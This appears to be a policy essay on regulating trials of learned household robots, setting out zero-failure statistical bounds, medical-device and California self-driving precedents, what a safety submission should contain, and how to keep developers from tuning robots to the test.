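One expected failure may be acceptable when a robot carries a cup of cold water, but not when it carries a knife. A regulator can set the number of expected harms it will accept in a stage, then divide that number by the upper bound on the failure rate to get the number of runs to allow. If a supervisor prevents some of the harm, the regulator also divides by the share of harm the supervisor misses. The accepted harms in this table are invented, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%.

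| Harm from a failure | Expected harms accepted | Trials without a supervisor | Trials with a supervisor who prevents nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spilled water | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Bruised hand | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| Serious injury | 0.001 | None | 1 |

In the bottom row, the 1% bound justifies only one trial, even with a good supervisor. To permit 100 trials, the authority would need a bound of 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

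Making failures less harmful is usually easier. The developer could slow the arm down, pad the gripper and stage 299 collisions with an instrumented dummy. If none exceeds the force that would cause a serious injury, at most 1% of collisions of that kind would. Multiplying this by the 1% bound on collisions gives a 0.01% bound on serious injuries, which is enough for 100 supervised trials. The staged collisions have to resemble the ones the robot would cause, including those with a person's face.

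The supervisor's reliability also needs evidence. To show that the supervisor misses at most one emergency in ten, the developer must stage 29 unannounced emergencies, and the supervisor must stop the robot in time in all of them. Each additional bound also adds a chance of error. If three bounds each have 95% confidence, confidence in the combined result can be as low as 85%, so a developer who needs 95% overall has to make each bound stricter.

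Stopping rules limit exposure only if a halt reaches the robots quickly. If one robot works at a time and the programme ends at the first failure, at most one failure can occur. But suppose 50 robots each run 20 trials in an eight-hour day. If news of a failure takes a working day to reach the person who can halt them, they will run another 1,000 trials, with about ten more failures expected at a 1% failure rate. With a two-minute delay, they would run about four more trials. Two minutes is realistic for a connected fleet, since California gives robotaxi companies that long to direct their cars away from an emergency, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

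### Medical device studies

American medical regulators have long let developers try a device on a few people before its safety is well established. The US Food and Drug Administration's page *Early Feasibility Studies (EFS) Program* describes studies that enrol a small number of subjects to check a device's initial safety and function. The results may lead the developer to change the device. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Two Draft Guidances to Facilitate Medical Device Clinical Trials* quotes a draft of the rules that put the usual number at fewer than ten initial subjects.

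If none of ten subjects suffers serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm is still 26%. The FDA can accept such a small study because the result doesn't clear the device for sale. Endovascular Today's *The FDA EFS Program* explains that approval of an early study may rest on less test data, and that developers finalise the design before a later, pivotal study. A robotics regulator could likewise treat 20 clean trials as a reason to allow more trials, but not sales.

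The FDA has two further tools that would suit robots. Under "staged approval", a study starts with a smaller group while the company gathers more data. Under "approval with conditions", a study can start while minor issues are unresolved, such as a method of analysis that the company can settle before it collects any data.

The comparison with robots does not hold for consent, because patients in these studies agree to take part and may have an illness that the device could treat, while a visitor to a house with a robot has not agreed to take part and may not benefit. Volunteers can replace visitors in the early stages, but not once the robot works in ordinary homes.

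Robot developers also have less reason to start with so few trials. The draft rules reserved early studies for questions that laboratory tests could not readily answer. A developer can find out whether a robot arm hits a person-sized object by testing it with a mannequin for a few days, but can't use a mannequin to learn how a living body reacts to an implant. An authority could fairly refuse to allow trials with people until the developer has done the tests that don't need them.

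### Permits for self-driving vehicles

California's rules, adopted in April 2026, are a closer precedent because they cover learned controllers that move among people who never agreed to a test. A manufacturer must test with a driver on board, then without one, before applying to offer a commercial service. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires 50,000 miles with a test driver before driverless testing for ordinary cars, 10,000 for low-speed vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that ordinary cars must then cover another 50,000 miles without a driver before deployment.

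In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the California DMV explains that it took the 50,000 miles from the test records of companies it had already approved. These figures aren't based on a target crash rate. The department calls the 50,000 miles a minimum and judges each application as a whole. That is sensible, because mileage alone is a poor way to tell good cars from bad ones. A car that crashes as often as human-driven vehicles has about a 72% chance of covering 100,000 miles without a police-recorded crash, and one that crashes twice as often still has a 52% chance.

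Most cases therefore depend on the department's judgement, and the law gives it wide discretion. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the final rules still don't define "unreasonable risk", the ground on which the department can refuse or revoke a permit, though they do require a safety case that covers at least 14 areas. When evidence of danger is weak, the department can also restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or weather conditions without revoking the permit.

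Miles also have to be driven in the right conditions. The SFCTA pointed out that under the draft, a manufacturer could name all of California as its operating area and qualify by driving the length of the state and back 30 times. Under California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), truck companies may count some miles from other states, but only if road types, speeds, climate and signs are similar enough to show that the truck can operate safely in California.

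After a listed change to its operations, a manufacturer must drive further test miles, 25,000 for cars and 250,000 for trucks. SVLG's *Public Comment Letter on revised AV Rules*, from a Silicon Valley business group, objects that seemingly arbitrary changes trigger the 250,000 miles, such as different operating hours or a few more local roads. The objection has some merit, since a truck that already drives at night on similar roads gains little from repeating the test. But the eight changes listed in the department's 2025 draft did not include a new software version as such, although an update can alter a learned controller far more than a change in operating hours does.

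An authority for household robots would lack several things that California has for self-driving cars. It would have no human injury rate to compare with, as police crash records provide for driving, because nobody records how often people injure each other while carrying pans across a kitchen. A supervisor often can't catch a falling humanoid, whereas a test driver can take over a car at once. Police officers can see a robotaxi run a red light, but the authority would learn about incidents in a home only if the owner or the company reported them. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) cites a representative of the data company iMerit who says humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in systems for learning from failures. iMerit has a commercial interest in that view, but an authority could reasonably ask to see such a system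 before permitting a second stage.

### What a submission should contain

Most of the weaknesses in published robot studies are cheap to avoid if the developer knows the requirements before testing starts. A regulator could require the following:

- A test plan, filed before the first trial, that defines a safety failure, fixes the number of trials and states whether an operator's halt counts.
- The results of every trial of the policy, including abandoned runs and earlier test series.
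- A one-sided upper bound for each type of harm, with the effective sample size behind it.
- The conditions of each trial and how often those conditions occur in the proposed use.
- The exact version of the policy, its settings and the robot's hardware.
- A repeat of part of the test by a laboratory that the developer did not choose.

If a developer runs three series of 20 trials and submits only the best, a robot that fails in 5% of trials has a 74% chance of producing at least one series with no failures. A filed test plan and numbered trial logs make the unreported series harder to hide.

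The definition of a reportable event can also exclude important evidence. The California DMV used to require companies to report every time a test driver switched off the automated system. It dropped this requirement because the count included routine and precautionary takeovers, and it now asks for reports of malfunctions that keep the system from driving reliably. That definition could be too narrow for a learned robot controller. A robot may reach towards someone's face without malfunctioning, and a supervisor's halt may be the only sign that something went wrong. A robot regulator should ask companies to report all halts, with video, and have someone outside the company sort them.

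Salako and Muhammad describe a useful log for a self-driving car's safety monitor. Each entry records the software version, the sensor data needed to review the monitor's decision, and the conditions (for example, a dry city street by day at 10 to 15 metres a second). A reviewer then uses a rule fixed in advance to judge whether the monitor was right, without using the monitor's own score. For a robot arm, the conditions could include the lighting, the object in the gripper and the distance to the nearest person.

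California's rules are weakest as a model on version control. The department had proposed that manufacturers submit a revised safety case within ten working days of any material change. It dropped this requirement after commenters complained that "material" was unclear and the burden heavy. The SFCTA had wanted resubmission at least yearly, since many small changes can add up to a large one. For learned policies, an authority could avoid arguing about what is material by treating any change to the weights as a new version. The developer would then have to repeat a short test or explain why the old evidence still applies.

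The independent repeat can be much smaller than the original test. If a developer reports 299 trials without a failure, an outside laboratory can run 59 more in about four hours. If the true failure rate is 5% or higher, the laboratory has at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The repeat is too small to reliably distinguish a rate of 1.5% from 1%, since a robot that fails in 1.5% of trials still has about a 41% chance of completing all 59 without a failure. But it would probably reveal a much higher rate hidden by bad labelling or a poor choice of trials.

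### Developers who tune a robot to the test

A developer who knows the test will prepare the robot for it. This is welcome if the test includes people in dark coats and the robot learns to recognise dark coats everywhere, but a problem if it learns only the coats, positions and lighting used in the test. A robot can learn this narrowly even if nobody intends it. X-VLA's success rate fell from 98% to 22% when testers moved an object a few centimetres.

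Ivrissimtzis and colleagues observe that developers may well calibrate a product to pass a zero-failure test before submitting it. Their own method for testing age-checking software sets the age threshold after the test, just high enough to catch every child in the test set. They warn that this can make the software look more reliable than it would with a threshold fixed beforehand.

Tuning a single detection threshold on the test cases does limited damage to the evidence. If someone sets the threshold just high enough to catch 299 randomly chosen children, regulators can still be 95% confident that it would miss at most 1% of other children from the same population. But a developer can retrain a policy with billions of weights on the test scenes until it passes all of them, and the clean record then provides no bound on failures in other scenes.

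An authority can remedy this by publishing the range of conditions and their frequencies, having the developer hand over the finished policy, and only then drawing the test scenes at random. The developer also has to submit settings such as the arm's speed and the distance at which it stops, and sell the robot with those settings. Otherwise, a robot could pass the test at half speed and work at full speed in a customer's kitchen.

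Developers whose robot fails should get another attempt if they have improved it. An authority could allow five attempts and demand 99% confidence in each. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% would then take 459 trials without a failure, instead of the 299 needed for 95% confidence. Each attempt needs new scenes, because the developer will have learned from the old ones.

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues point out that adding cases to a zero-failure test can only make it harder to pass, so an authority can keep last year's scenes and add this year's without lowering the standard. Only the new scenes should count towards the bound, but comparing results on the old and new scenes can reveal whether the robot was tuned to the old ones. Suppose a robot passes 299 old scenes and fails in 3 of 59 new ones of the same kind. If both sets were equally hard for it, the chance that all three failures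 would fall among the new scenes is about 0.4%, so the authority would have good reason to disregard the 299 passes.
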